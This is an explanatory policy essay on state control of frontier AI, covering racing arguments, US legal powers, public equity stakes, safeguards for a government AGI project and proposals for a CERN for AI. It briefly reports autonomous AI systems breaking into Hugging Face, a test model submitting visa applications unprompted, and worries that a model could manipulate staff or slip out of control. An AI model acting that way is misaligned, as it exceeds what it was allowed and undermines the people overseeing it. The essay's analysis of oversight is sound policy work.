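Chessen and Martell do not object to a large national programme, but they oppose a secret military one because they think people adopt a technology only when they trust it. They cite nuclear power as a warning, since by their count it has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years and still lost the public's confidence, partly because people associated it with the bomb. They also doubt that the United States would win a construction race. China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States.

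Chessen and Martell would rather copy Apollo, which was civilian, public and popular. An Apollo-style programme would fund safety research, shared data, energy and AI education, and help small businesses adopt the technology. They would judge it by how widely Americans benefited, because they think national power comes more from using a technology across the economy than from inventing it first.

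The strongest objection to their plan is that it does not address Aschenbrenner's worry. Wide adoption at home would not prevent the theft of a model that could do serious military harm, and a more open programme might make theft easier. Apollo, like the Manhattan Project, had a single goal and a clear end point, so it is no closer to AI in that respect. Their nuclear example is also weaker than it looks, because the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did much of the damage to public trust. But a programme of adoption, education and energy would be useful even if AGI never arrived, whereas no one can claim that for a race to acquire it.

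Gibbons gives another reason to distrust the military model. Aschenbrenner wants a "sane chain of command", but the American president alone can order a nuclear launch. Members of Congress have proposed limits on that power, and polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with it. Aschenbrenner answers that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

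### Whether a takeover is inevitable

Military importance has rarely been enough for the state to take control of a technology, though Aschenbrenner thinks the state will step in on AI because it will be decisive in war. Modern armies cannot fight without steel, electricity, computers or jet engines, and American companies supply nearly all of these. The Pentagon buys what it needs and keeps secret only the last few steps of production, such as designing a stealth bomber from ordinary engines and materials. The atomic bomb was unusual because the state controlled almost the whole production chain.

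AI could follow either pattern. A general model may be an input like electricity, useful to an army only when combined with secret data and specialised software. In that case, the government can protect the data and software and leave the model to private companies. But if the model can plan and carry out a cyberattack as soon as someone copies it, the weights themselves are a weapon.

The reply to the electricity comparison is therefore that a model, unlike a power station, can be copied onto a hard drive and stolen. Chips and very large data centres also give governments a convenient point of control, which the electrical industry never offered. The reply has become stronger since 2024, because models now need much less added software to do long tasks. Even so, a government worried about theft could demand military-grade security from private companies, as it does from arms makers. The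 joint venture Aschenbrenner envisages is close to this arrangement. If ordinary contracts count as "The Project", his forecast is much more likely to be right, but also much less interesting.

### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

The case for racing to build artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks) assumes that the first state to have it gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their survival first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both premises for the sake of argument and concludes that they make a race too dangerous to start.

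A decisive advantage over China would have to defeat its nuclear deterrent. A rational Chinese government would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project finished. It would hold back if it expected to steal the results or win the race itself, but in either case the United States could not count on a lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

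The United States could survive the race and still lose control of the technology. A rival would fall decisively behind only if the technology improved very suddenly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the Americans kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over China, which could end the liberal democracy the project was meant to save.

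Katzke and Futerman then ask whether two governments that understood all this would race anyway. In a prisoner's dilemma they would, because each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is instead a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. The payoffs below are their illustrative numbers, arranged to match their explanation because their printed table appears to swap the two outcomes in which only one government races.

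| One government's payoff | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that checks on a treaty could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

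The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone and winning. If that value is *W*, restraint is better only when *p* is above 1/(11 − *W*). At *W* = 8, a government needs to be at least 33 per cent confident that its rival will also hold back. At *W* = 10 or more, no amount of confidence is enough, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A president who believed that American scientists would control the system and that the constitution would survive would put *W* well above 10. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely a winner is to lose control of its own system or its own government.

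Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. An inspection system that lowered the second figure below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

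Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspection because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and because they expect these to be separate from the data centres used for civilian AI. The second assumption looks doubtful in 2026. Companies train their best models in the same kind of data centres that serve their customers, and sometimes in the same buildings. Satellite images can show that a data centre exists but not what its chips are computing. To find that out, inspectors would have to go inside, where they could also learn commercial and military secrets. Katzke and Futerman themselves cite researchers who blame this problem for the failure of many arms-control efforts.

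Katzke and Futerman may also overstate the risk of a preventive attack. The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and neither it nor the Soviet Union went to war to protect or break that monopoly, though the early bombs were too few to be decisive in their sense.

Refusing to start a Manhattan Project would not produce restraint, which is a harder problem for their argument. American and Chinese companies are already competing to build more capable systems, and if Beijing believed that an American company was close to superintelligence, it would have the same reason to attack as it would if the US military ran the project. An agreement would have to stop private training runs as well. To enforce that, each government would need more power over its own companies than either has used so far.

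## How could a government take control of frontier AI firms, and how far has it gone?

A government could stop or direct private training runs without owning the companies that do them. US officials could require reports from developers, examine models before release, set conditions on a release, make developers fill government orders first, buy shares in a company, or seize it outright. These steps run mostly from weak to strong, except for buying shares, which can earn the government money without giving it any say over a model.

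| Means | What the state gets | Main limit in US law | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Knowledge of training runs, test results and accidents | Needs a statute, or a broad reading of an old one | A federal task force is building a reporting system |
| Access before release | Time to test a model and use it early | An executive order alone cannot oblige a company to take part | Voluntary 30-day review since June |
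| Release conditions | Power to delay or restrict a model | No federal licensing law | Officials restricted Fable 5 on unclear authority |
| Priority orders | First claim on chips, computing time and services | Must serve national defence; largely untested on AI models | Threatened against Anthropic in February |
| Equity stake | Dividends and gains; votes only if the shares carry them | Congress controls taxes and spending | Stakes in 41 companies, including Intel |
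| Seizure | Weights, data centres and contracts, but not the staff | Needs an act of Congress and compensation for the owners | Not attempted |

### What US law allows

In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make AI developers share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. The duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). The order did not require companies to run any particular test. Because the duty rested on a presidential order, President Trump was able to end it by revoking the order in January 2025.

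An executive order can tell federal agencies to test new models, but it cannot make companies hand them over unless an existing law gives it that power. It also needs legal authority to set conditions on a model's release, and Congress has not passed a licensing law. Officials can use export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, or put pressure on the cloud companies that host a model. A developer could argue in court that a ban on publishing weights restricts free speech. American courts have given published computer code some protection, but the law on weights is unsettled.

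Priority orders are stronger because a company cannot simply decline them. The Defense Production Act also lets a president allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a president might use these powers to reserve so much compute that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model. The companies would stay in private hands but would have to stop their own frontier training. Courts probably would not allow this without a vote in Congress, because the Supreme Court has in recent years expected clear authorization from Congress before officials use an old law to make decisions of great economic importance.

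The leading case on seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills before a strike could close them. Two months later, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to do this. Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. In a separate opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved an action, weakest when Congress has opposed it, and uncertain when Congress has been silent.

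A president seizing a company today would have less statutory support than Truman had. The Defense Production Act originally let the government requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. A 1948 law on military conscription still allows a president to take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote it with factories in mind, and it would be an awkward basis for seizing a model that millions of civilians use.

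Congress could authorise a seizure, but the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners "just compensation", which usually means the market price. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under this clause, so model weights and training methods probably count too. The security researcher Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe talk in June 2026 of trillion-dollar valuations for OpenAI and Anthropic (*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*). At a trillion dollars each, the two companies would cost ten times the federal research and development portfolio, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion.

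The government would usually owe a firm nothing for a rule that delays a model's release, because courts rarely order compensation unless a regulation destroys most of a property's value. Any administration therefore has a strong financial reason to try rules and pressure before considering a takeover.

### Who decides what a model may do

The Pentagon came close to testing the law on priority orders in February 2026. Anthropic had put its Claude models into classified government systems on condition that nobody used them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act to remove the limits. He also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic's chief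 executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the threats contradicted each other, because Hegseth was calling the company a danger while treating its product as essential.

Anthropic still refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon applied the label, but the government did not issue a priority order. Anthropic sued, and the courts initially disagreed about whether to suspend the label while the cases continued.

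An order under the act might well have failed. Commerce Department rules generally let a supplier reject a priority order for something it does not normally sell, and Anthropic did not sell a version of Claude without those limits. The government could have argued that it wanted the same model on different terms. No court has decided between these arguments.

The Cairo Review describes the dispute as one about who sets the boundary between safe use and military necessity. The Pentagon could argue that the government is elected and Anthropic is not. The company could reply that much harmful surveillance is lawful only because Congress has not yet restricted it. The government could punish Anthropic for its answer but could not get the model it wanted, and it still needed the company. By early June, reports suggested that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually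 good at finding software flaws, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

In late May, the White House pulled back an executive order that was reportedly stronger than the one Trump signed on 2 June (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). The signed order asks all developers to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. Officials test the models against classified benchmarks and promise confidentiality. The order rejects any licensing scheme.

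The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believe the government expects early access and regular consultation about major launches. A company can legally refuse, but the government is a large customer, controls export permits and recently blacklisted one of the company's competitors.

Soon afterwards, the government temporarily restricted Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way around the model's safeguards but had given no evidence or details. Public reports suggest that Amazon Web Services, which supplies Anthropic with cloud computing, had alerted officials. The Cairo Review says the National Security Agency, the Commerce Department and national-security officials were probably all involved, but it could not establish which of them made the decision.

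A cloud company is well placed to notice misuse, but it makes an awkward regulator. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main investors and sells its own AI models, so it can have commercial reasons to raise an alarm or keep quiet. The affair also showed that there is no settled procedure for a developer that disagrees with officials. Even someone who thinks the restriction was right has reason to want a rule about what evidence the government must show, how long a suspension can last and where a company can appeal.

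More serious incidents followed. In one, in July, OpenAI's autonomous systems broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Trump still resisted tighter regulation. Jay Clayton, whom he named on 4 October to lead the Super Intelligence Force, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026).

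The other leaders of the force are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that the force answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff.

The force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120 days end in mid-February 2027. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate corrections. Michael is to build a system through which developers warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. Companies still have some reason to heed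 the leaders' warning, because Ferguson's agency can investigate them and Michael's department buys from them.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation" (the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). Prosecutors can act against a company that breaks an existing law, but this does not give them power to approve a training run. On 3 December, officials and the six companies that had signed the White House accord set dates for its voluntary controls (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

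### A share of the profits or a say in decisions

Politicians were also discussing public ownership. On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and give Americans dividends, voting rights and representation on company boards. Sanders said this would also let the government block decisions that could harm people (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

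David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected on 5 June. He thought AI executives had brought the proposal on themselves by predicting mass job losses, and joked that he could almost support it as a "stupidity tax". But he warned that an AI under central government control could rewrite history, watch citizens and make public benefits depend on approved behaviour. Hours later, Trump told reporters he wanted to make the public a partner in the AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had first suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* that by July, Altman was proposing that leading developers each give 5 per cent of their shares to a public fund.

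These proposals differ in how much control they would give the government. The US government took 9.9 per cent of Intel in August 2025, but it has no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, so it can profit from Intel without running it. At U.S. Steel it has a golden share, which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. Altman's proposal for a 5 per cent stake is closer to the Intel arrangement. Sanders wants the government to have both the money and control, and most of Sacks's warning applies to control.

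The payout from a public stake might disappoint people. If an AI company earned $100 billion a year after tax and paid all of it to shareholders, a 5 per cent stake would bring in $5 billion, or about $15 for each American, and a 50 per cent stake about $147 each. The existing 21 per cent federal tax on the company's profits would already raise about $27 billion. For now, there may be no profits to share. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion in 2026 and $44 billion in total from 2023 to 2029, according to Lichtenberg, though Anthropic was close to its first profitable quarter.

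The best financial argument for a government stake is that shares can gain value long before a company pays dividends, though they can also lose value. The government paid $8.9 billion for its Intel shares, whose value rose to as much as $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion (Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*).

Owning ordinary shares is a slow and indirect way for a government to make AI safer. Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers, but they seldom decide when to release a model. A holder of exactly half the votes can block a resolution but cannot pass one alone. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders have special shares with ten votes each, so half of the stock could carry much less than half of the votes. When officials worried about Fable 5, they restricted it quickly without owning any of Anthropic.

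Ownership could even make the state less careful. If every household received an AI dividend, delaying a profitable model would cost voters money. Kalash worries that a part-owner would hesitate to investigate its own company, and that developers might see giving up a small stake as a cheap way to protect themselves politically from antitrust cases or a forced break-up. He wants any company with a public stake to remain subject to competition, liability and safety law, with no promise of rescue. Those conditions would reduce the conflict of interest, but they would also prevent the government from using its shares to make a company safer, so it would have to do that by law.

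The tax could face a constitutional challenge. The Constitution requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax among the states by population, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether a general tax on wealth counts as one. Companies could also argue that handing over half their stock is a seizure without compensation. Voluntary gifts like those Altman proposed would avoid both objections, but the companies would choose how much to give and on what terms.

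The Trump administration has taken stakes in private companies without waiting for Congress. It had stakes in about 20 companies in June and 41 by the start of December, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Earlier governments also bought shares in private companies, but usually in a war or crisis and with lawmakers' approval. Trump has also considered a stake in Nvidia, but worried that it might expose the government to accusations of insider trading. A January 2026 rule already gives the Treasury a share of Nvidia's revenue from certain chip sales to China (Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026)).

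### The case for a rescue and the case against

Schneier and Nathan Sanders would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic only if they failed in the market. They think this could happen because frontier models cost a great deal to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are only slightly worse. Each company's researchers would join something like a national laboratory, and its computing would become a regulated utility, as water and electricity often are. The new agencies would not keep training rival models to impress investors, and would aim to make AI useful rather than to replace people with AGI.

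Waiting for an AI company to go bankrupt has a large legal advantage, because the government could then buy its assets from willing sellers instead of seizing them. The assets would also be cheap. The United States did something similar in September 2008, when it took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac under a law that Congress had passed that July.

The purchase would still be expensive to maintain. If customers would not pay enough to cover the cost of new models, taxpayers would have to make up the difference every year, or the public laboratory would fall behind. The proposal also does not cover the companies most likely to survive a crash, such as Google, which can fund AI research from its other businesses. Schneier and Sanders have no plan for taking over the two companies if both prosper.

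The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market policy group in Washington, opposes public ownership in any form. It argues that "Government participation in profits inevitably becomes government participation in direction" (Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*). It says that when the state invests in, buys from, regulates and subsidises the same company, nobody can tell a business decision from a political one. It also complains that AI companies are helping to design this system, citing an OpenAI plan for public wealth funds and new welfare programmes.

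The word "inevitably" is too strong, since the Intel agreement gives the state very little formal control. The institute also overlooks how much influence a government has over companies in which it owns no stake. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after dismissing him, and CBS News describes the White House's role in his return as instrumental. The US government owned no Nvidia shares at the time. A ban on public stakes would remove one conflict of interest, but politicians could still interfere in the companies.

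### Control in stages

A third view is that a takeover is unlikely because the government can get what it wants in smaller steps. The Cairo Review predicts that the government will first demand information, then require its approval for some training runs and releases, and then bring the leading developers into classified work and direct some of their computing capacity. The companies would come to resemble arms makers such as Lockheed Martin. The government would nationalise them only if these steps failed or a crisis occurred.

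The Cairo Review lists four events that could speed up government control of AI firms: a model crossing a widely recognised danger threshold, officials learning of a major training run too late, the armed forces coming to depend on one company's model, or China making a sudden advance. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence.

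There are good practical reasons to expect governments to take partial control of AI firms rather than seize them. At Google and Meta, AI development is closely tied to search, advertising and cloud services, so a government could not separate the AI lab without damaging the rest of the business. With partial control, the government would also avoid paying most of the compensation that a seizure would require.

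But the events of 2026 did not follow the sequence closely. Claude was working in classified systems, which belongs to the third stage, before any lasting federal reporting duty existed. The 2023 reporting duty ended in 2025, so control can also shrink. Mythos arguably crossed the first danger threshold, and the break-in at Hugging Face alarmed Congress, yet Trump responded with a voluntary accord and a task force. This supports the prediction that a takeover is not close, but it is weaker evidence that each incident will increase the state's power.

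The theory is also hard to prove wrong, because almost any contract, rule or phone call from an official can count as another step toward government control. It would look mistaken if Congress passed a law that gave regulators specific powers and forbade informal ones, or if the government lost a court case and gave up.

Improvised controls, such as Washington's unexplained restriction of Fable 5, give foreign customers a reason to prefer open Chinese models that no American official can switch off. Beijing has even less need than Washington to seize its laboratories, because it already has a dense system of filings, subsidies and guidance. The Cairo Review argues that a takeover there could drive away the researchers who make the laboratories valuable.

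### Staff and safety in a state-run project

The US government would face the same difficulty. It could take over the weights and data centres but could not compel the researchers who know how to build the next model to stay. Schneier and Sanders would bring salaries into line with the civil service and let anyone dissatisfied leave. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at about $200,000 a year, while the best-known AI researchers can earn millions. Lockwood's objection that a public laboratory would have to pay its best engineers more than the president therefore also applies to their plan.

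Staff would be easier to keep after a market crash, because shares in a failed company are worthless and fewer competitors would be hiring. Taking over a thriving company would be much harder, since its staff would lose valuable shares and could quickly find work elsewhere. The government could pay more than the civil-service scale allows by using contractors, whose employees are not civil servants. Contractors already run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories, though Congress might object to salaries in the millions.

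Hastings-Woodhouse asks how a single US AGI project could avoid disaster, without taking a position on whether there should be one. She proposes safeguards based partly on interviews with experts. Her main concern is that junior engineers will notice a danger first but that the news will not reach anyone who can act on it.

She would have technical teams report at fixed intervals, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) had grown by a set factor. Existing company policies call for new tests at every doubling (OpenAI), every fourfold increase (Anthropic) or every sixfold increase (Google DeepMind). Over a hundredfold increase, a project would produce six reports under OpenAI's rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's.

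Urgent warnings would go through a channel like CRITIC, which US agencies use to alert the president to a threat. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. For less urgent disagreements, she suggests copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three experts reviews an employee's technical objection. A representative could present the objection to keep the employee anonymous. She would also broaden whistleblower protection for contractors. The law covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but such a danger is hard to prove when a model has not yet done anything.

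Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting any member of the technical staff stop a training run. One designated colleague would carry out the instruction and would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might then have an hour to justify the halt in writing, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior staff. Toyota similarly lets any worker on a production line pull a cord to stop it. Because an employee could abuse this power to sabotage the project, Hastings-Woodhouse also considers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause.

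A supermajority of a civilian board of technical experts would have to approve the start of pre-training and of post-training, the first internal use, and every extension of the model's access to other systems. The engineers would have to present a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the risk was below an agreed limit. American regulators already require reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet make a safety case for a model far more capable than today's, and Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

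Such a pause would be easier without a domestic rival, but fear of losing to China could still persuade the board to accept weak evidence. Private developers could also adopt most of these safeguards, so the safeguards alone are not a reason for a takeover.

The hardest part would be making the board independent. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give it binding authority, and the president to be able to order an immediate halt at any time. Since 2020, the Supreme Court has made it easier for presidents to dismiss the heads of federal agencies, so Congress might not be able to protect the board's members from dismissal. If it couldn't, a president who wanted to go faster could replace anyone who voted to wait.

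## Would a CERN for AI work?

CERN appeals to people who want neither a company nor a single government to control frontier AI, partly because 25 states own it together and no president could dismiss its governing council.

### How CERN works

Twelve European states signed CERN's convention in 1953, and it took effect in September 1954. None of them could afford to match the American particle accelerators alone, and many of their best physicists were leaving for the United States. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared laboratory in 1949, and the American physicist Isidor Rabi took the idea to UNESCO in 1950. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, thinks Washington helped because it wanted West Germany back in European science and hoped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. His account is informal and partly guesswork, but the United States, then the leading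 scientific power, did support CERN. It has much less reason today to help other countries build a rival to its own AI companies.

CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the organisation to publish its results or make them available in some other way. The Council makes most decisions by simple majority but must be unanimous to admit a new member. Members contribute to the annual budget of about 1.3 billion Swiss francs in proportion to their national income. Germany contributes about a fifth but has the same vote as Slovakia. As an intergovernmental organisation, CERN has legal immunities that Chatham House thinks make it less exposed to political pressure than any national laboratory. Politics can still affect it, as when the Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine.

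CERN employs about 2,700 people, but more than 12,000 outside scientists use its machines. The largest is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which collides protons in a 27-kilometre ring. CERN built and runs the collider, while universities and institutes from dozens of countries designed, built and largely paid for the detectors that record the collisions. About 3,000 physicists work on the biggest detector, ATLAS, and most of them analyse its data at their home institutions. CERN's Council approved the LHC in 1994, it started up in 2008, and CERN plans to run it until about 2041.

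### Two projects that went worse

CERN is the most successful project of its kind, so judging by it alone would be misleading. The United States began building a larger collider in Texas, the Superconducting Super Collider, with a planned ring of 87 kilometres and nearly three times the LHC's collision energy. President Reagan approved it in 1987 at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. By 1993 estimates had passed $11 billion, and Congress cancelled the project after about $2 billion had been spent and 23 kilometres of tunnel dug.

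The Energy Department had hoped for well over a billion dollars from other countries, but it had already chosen the site and design, and it got little more than a promise of $50 million from India. The project also had to win a vote in Congress every year. The LHC went well over budget too, in 2001, but CERN had an existing tunnel, a permanent staff and members bound by treaty, so it was able to finish the collider, though late, by cutting other work and borrowing money.

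ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in southern France, shows that a treaty doesn't guarantee good management. The European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed the agreement in 2006. They expected a first test in 2016 and a cost of about €6 billion. Research is now due to begin in 2034, and the cost has passed €20 billion.

Part of the trouble is that members make about nine-tenths of their contributions as components, because each government wanted its own industry to learn how to make them. South Korea built four of the nine sections of the main reactor vessel and Europe built the other five. When the first sections arrived, their edges did not fit well enough to weld, and the repairs took years.

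An AI laboratory could avoid this problem. It would buy standard chips and servers, and Chatham House points out that it could add them in modules much faster than physicists can build an accelerator. But its member countries would still want something for their money, and the obvious request would be a data centre at home.

### What people mean by the name

Some proposals would give scientists a shared tool. In 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers recommended EDIRAS, a distributed institute that would help researchers in every field use AI. Holger Hoos, a professor of AI at RWTH Aachen who had campaigned for a CERN for AI for six years, welcomed the attention. But he thought the plan was too narrow, mainly because it would do little for industry or government, according to Science|Business' *Science advisors back call for CERN for AI to aid research*.

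Hoos wants Europe to be independent of American and Chinese technology. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Irgens and Hoos accuse the Commission of borrowing the name "CERN for AI" and diluting its meaning. They want a coalition of EU states and like-minded countries to found a genuine one. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises the plan as one research centre, based on a treaty and under public control, that would bring together people, machines and long-term funding.

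Others want a laboratory for safety research. In *A CERN for AI and the global governance*, the cognitive scientist Marcus still supports the idea, which he first proposed in 2017. The laboratory might study other developers' models without training its own frontier model, and could supply tests and auditing tools that companies have little reason to pay for.

The most ambitious version would build advanced AI jointly. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he had long hoped the world's best researchers would take the last steps to AGI together, in an international body like CERN. He wanted philosophers, economists and social scientists to take part too, but acknowledged that international cooperation was difficult at the time. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* also proposes making this kind of work illegal anywhere else.

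In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage also sketches a joint project, but warns that designs called a "CERN for AI" can lead to very different outcomes. They differ on whether existing companies would continue alongside the project and who could sell its inventions. He was unsure whether to keep using the term. His doubt seems justified, because a government could support a scientific computing service but strongly oppose a shared AGI project, and newspapers would call both a CERN for AI.

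### A design with a budget

The most detailed plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. In *CERN for AI* (2024), Juijn, Pataki and colleagues proposed that the EU spend €30–35 billion over three years on a laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI. Their central estimate is €31.5 billion.

| Item | Assumption | Cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units at about €65,000 each | €13bn |
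| Network | Links within and between racks of servers | €5bn |
| Buildings and cooling | 470 megawatts at €14m per megawatt | €6.5bn |
| Staff | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year | €4.5bn |
| Energy | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | €1.5bn |
| Other operations | Maintenance and governance | €1bn |

The energy figure looks too high, since the stated assumptions about power, use and price give about €0.9 billion. The staff figure of half a million euros a year per person is far more than European public bodies normally pay, though well below what companies offer the best-known researchers.

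The machine could complete a training run at least ten times as large as the largest of 2025. Each GB200 unit contains two processors, each of which can perform about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision. If all the processors worked on one model for 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed, they would complete about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, so a laboratory that opened in 2028 would probably start about a year behind the companies, even if it stopped all other work to train that one model.

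Juijn and colleagues want a CERN for AI to pay for three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches rather than compete with American companies, which they accept will keep better machines and years of confidential know-how. The programmes might include work on mathematical guarantees of how a system will behave, or on tracing what happens inside a trained model. They think companies copy each other and therefore tend to fail in the same ways.

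The follow-up design, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), takes its research structure from ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. After defending their plans during a three-month trial, programme directors would get money and wide freedom for five to seven years. Universities and companies across Europe would do most of the less sensitive work, while permanent staff at a secure central site would do the dangerous or secret work, such as AI for cybersecurity. At least a quarter of the money and compute would go to basic research, so that product development did not crowd it out.

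Petropoulos and colleagues say the laboratory should still be worthwhile if only about 10 per cent of its programmes succeed. That standard is dangerous for a laboratory with so few programmes. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 65 per cent with ten programmes and 27 per cent with three. A research agency with a hundred small grants can expect some successes at those odds, but this laboratory could easily spend €30 billion and have none.

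Member governments would appoint the director and approve major releases, but would stay out of daily decisions. Their voting power would depend partly on how much they had paid, unlike at CERN. Two boards of independent experts would advise them, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on scaling up and releasing models. The laboratory would publish the weights of safe models, license riskier ones to approved companies, and keep the most dangerous on its own servers.

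Full membership would be open at first to EU and European Economic Area states and to close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Partial members would pay less and see only the less sensitive work. Other members could suspend a member's vote, cut off its access to technology, or expel it for leaking secrets.

Petropoulos and colleagues would set up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that governments and companies can fund together under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. EuroHPC, which buys Europe's public supercomputers, is one, and it began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. A new treaty could take years, as CERN's did. However, the EU's auditors found that EuroHPC could recruit only 21 more staff in 2023, for a total of 36. Petropoulos and colleagues blame hiring rules that EuroHPC chose to adopt, and think a new body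 could avoid them. But governments would have to let it pay far more than they pay their own officials.

The treaty that Irgens and Hoos prefer would take longer to agree but would be harder to undo. Durability matters because the €30–35 billion covers only three years. CERN's founders promised to stay for at least seven, and Petropoulos and colleagues want a similar commitment.

### What the EU has paid for

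In July 2024, while seeking a second term as Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI research council modelled on CERN. The Commission launched the resulting body, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), in Copenhagen in November 2025.

RAISE has no central laboratory. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) describes it as a virtual institute, and a Commission official said at the launch conference that it was about "connecting the dots" between existing scientists. According to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025), RAISE's core is €107 million of grant calls in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The planned calls include about €30 million for scientific models in fields such as materials and climate, €32 million for laboratory automation, and further sums for research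 networks and doctoral students.

RAISE's first funding was €3 million for coordination. Most of its remaining calls were part of the 2026–27 programme, and Science|Business warned that some projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. The Commission also planned to move €600 million from Horizon Europe to the gigafactories, nearly six times the value of RAISE's calls.

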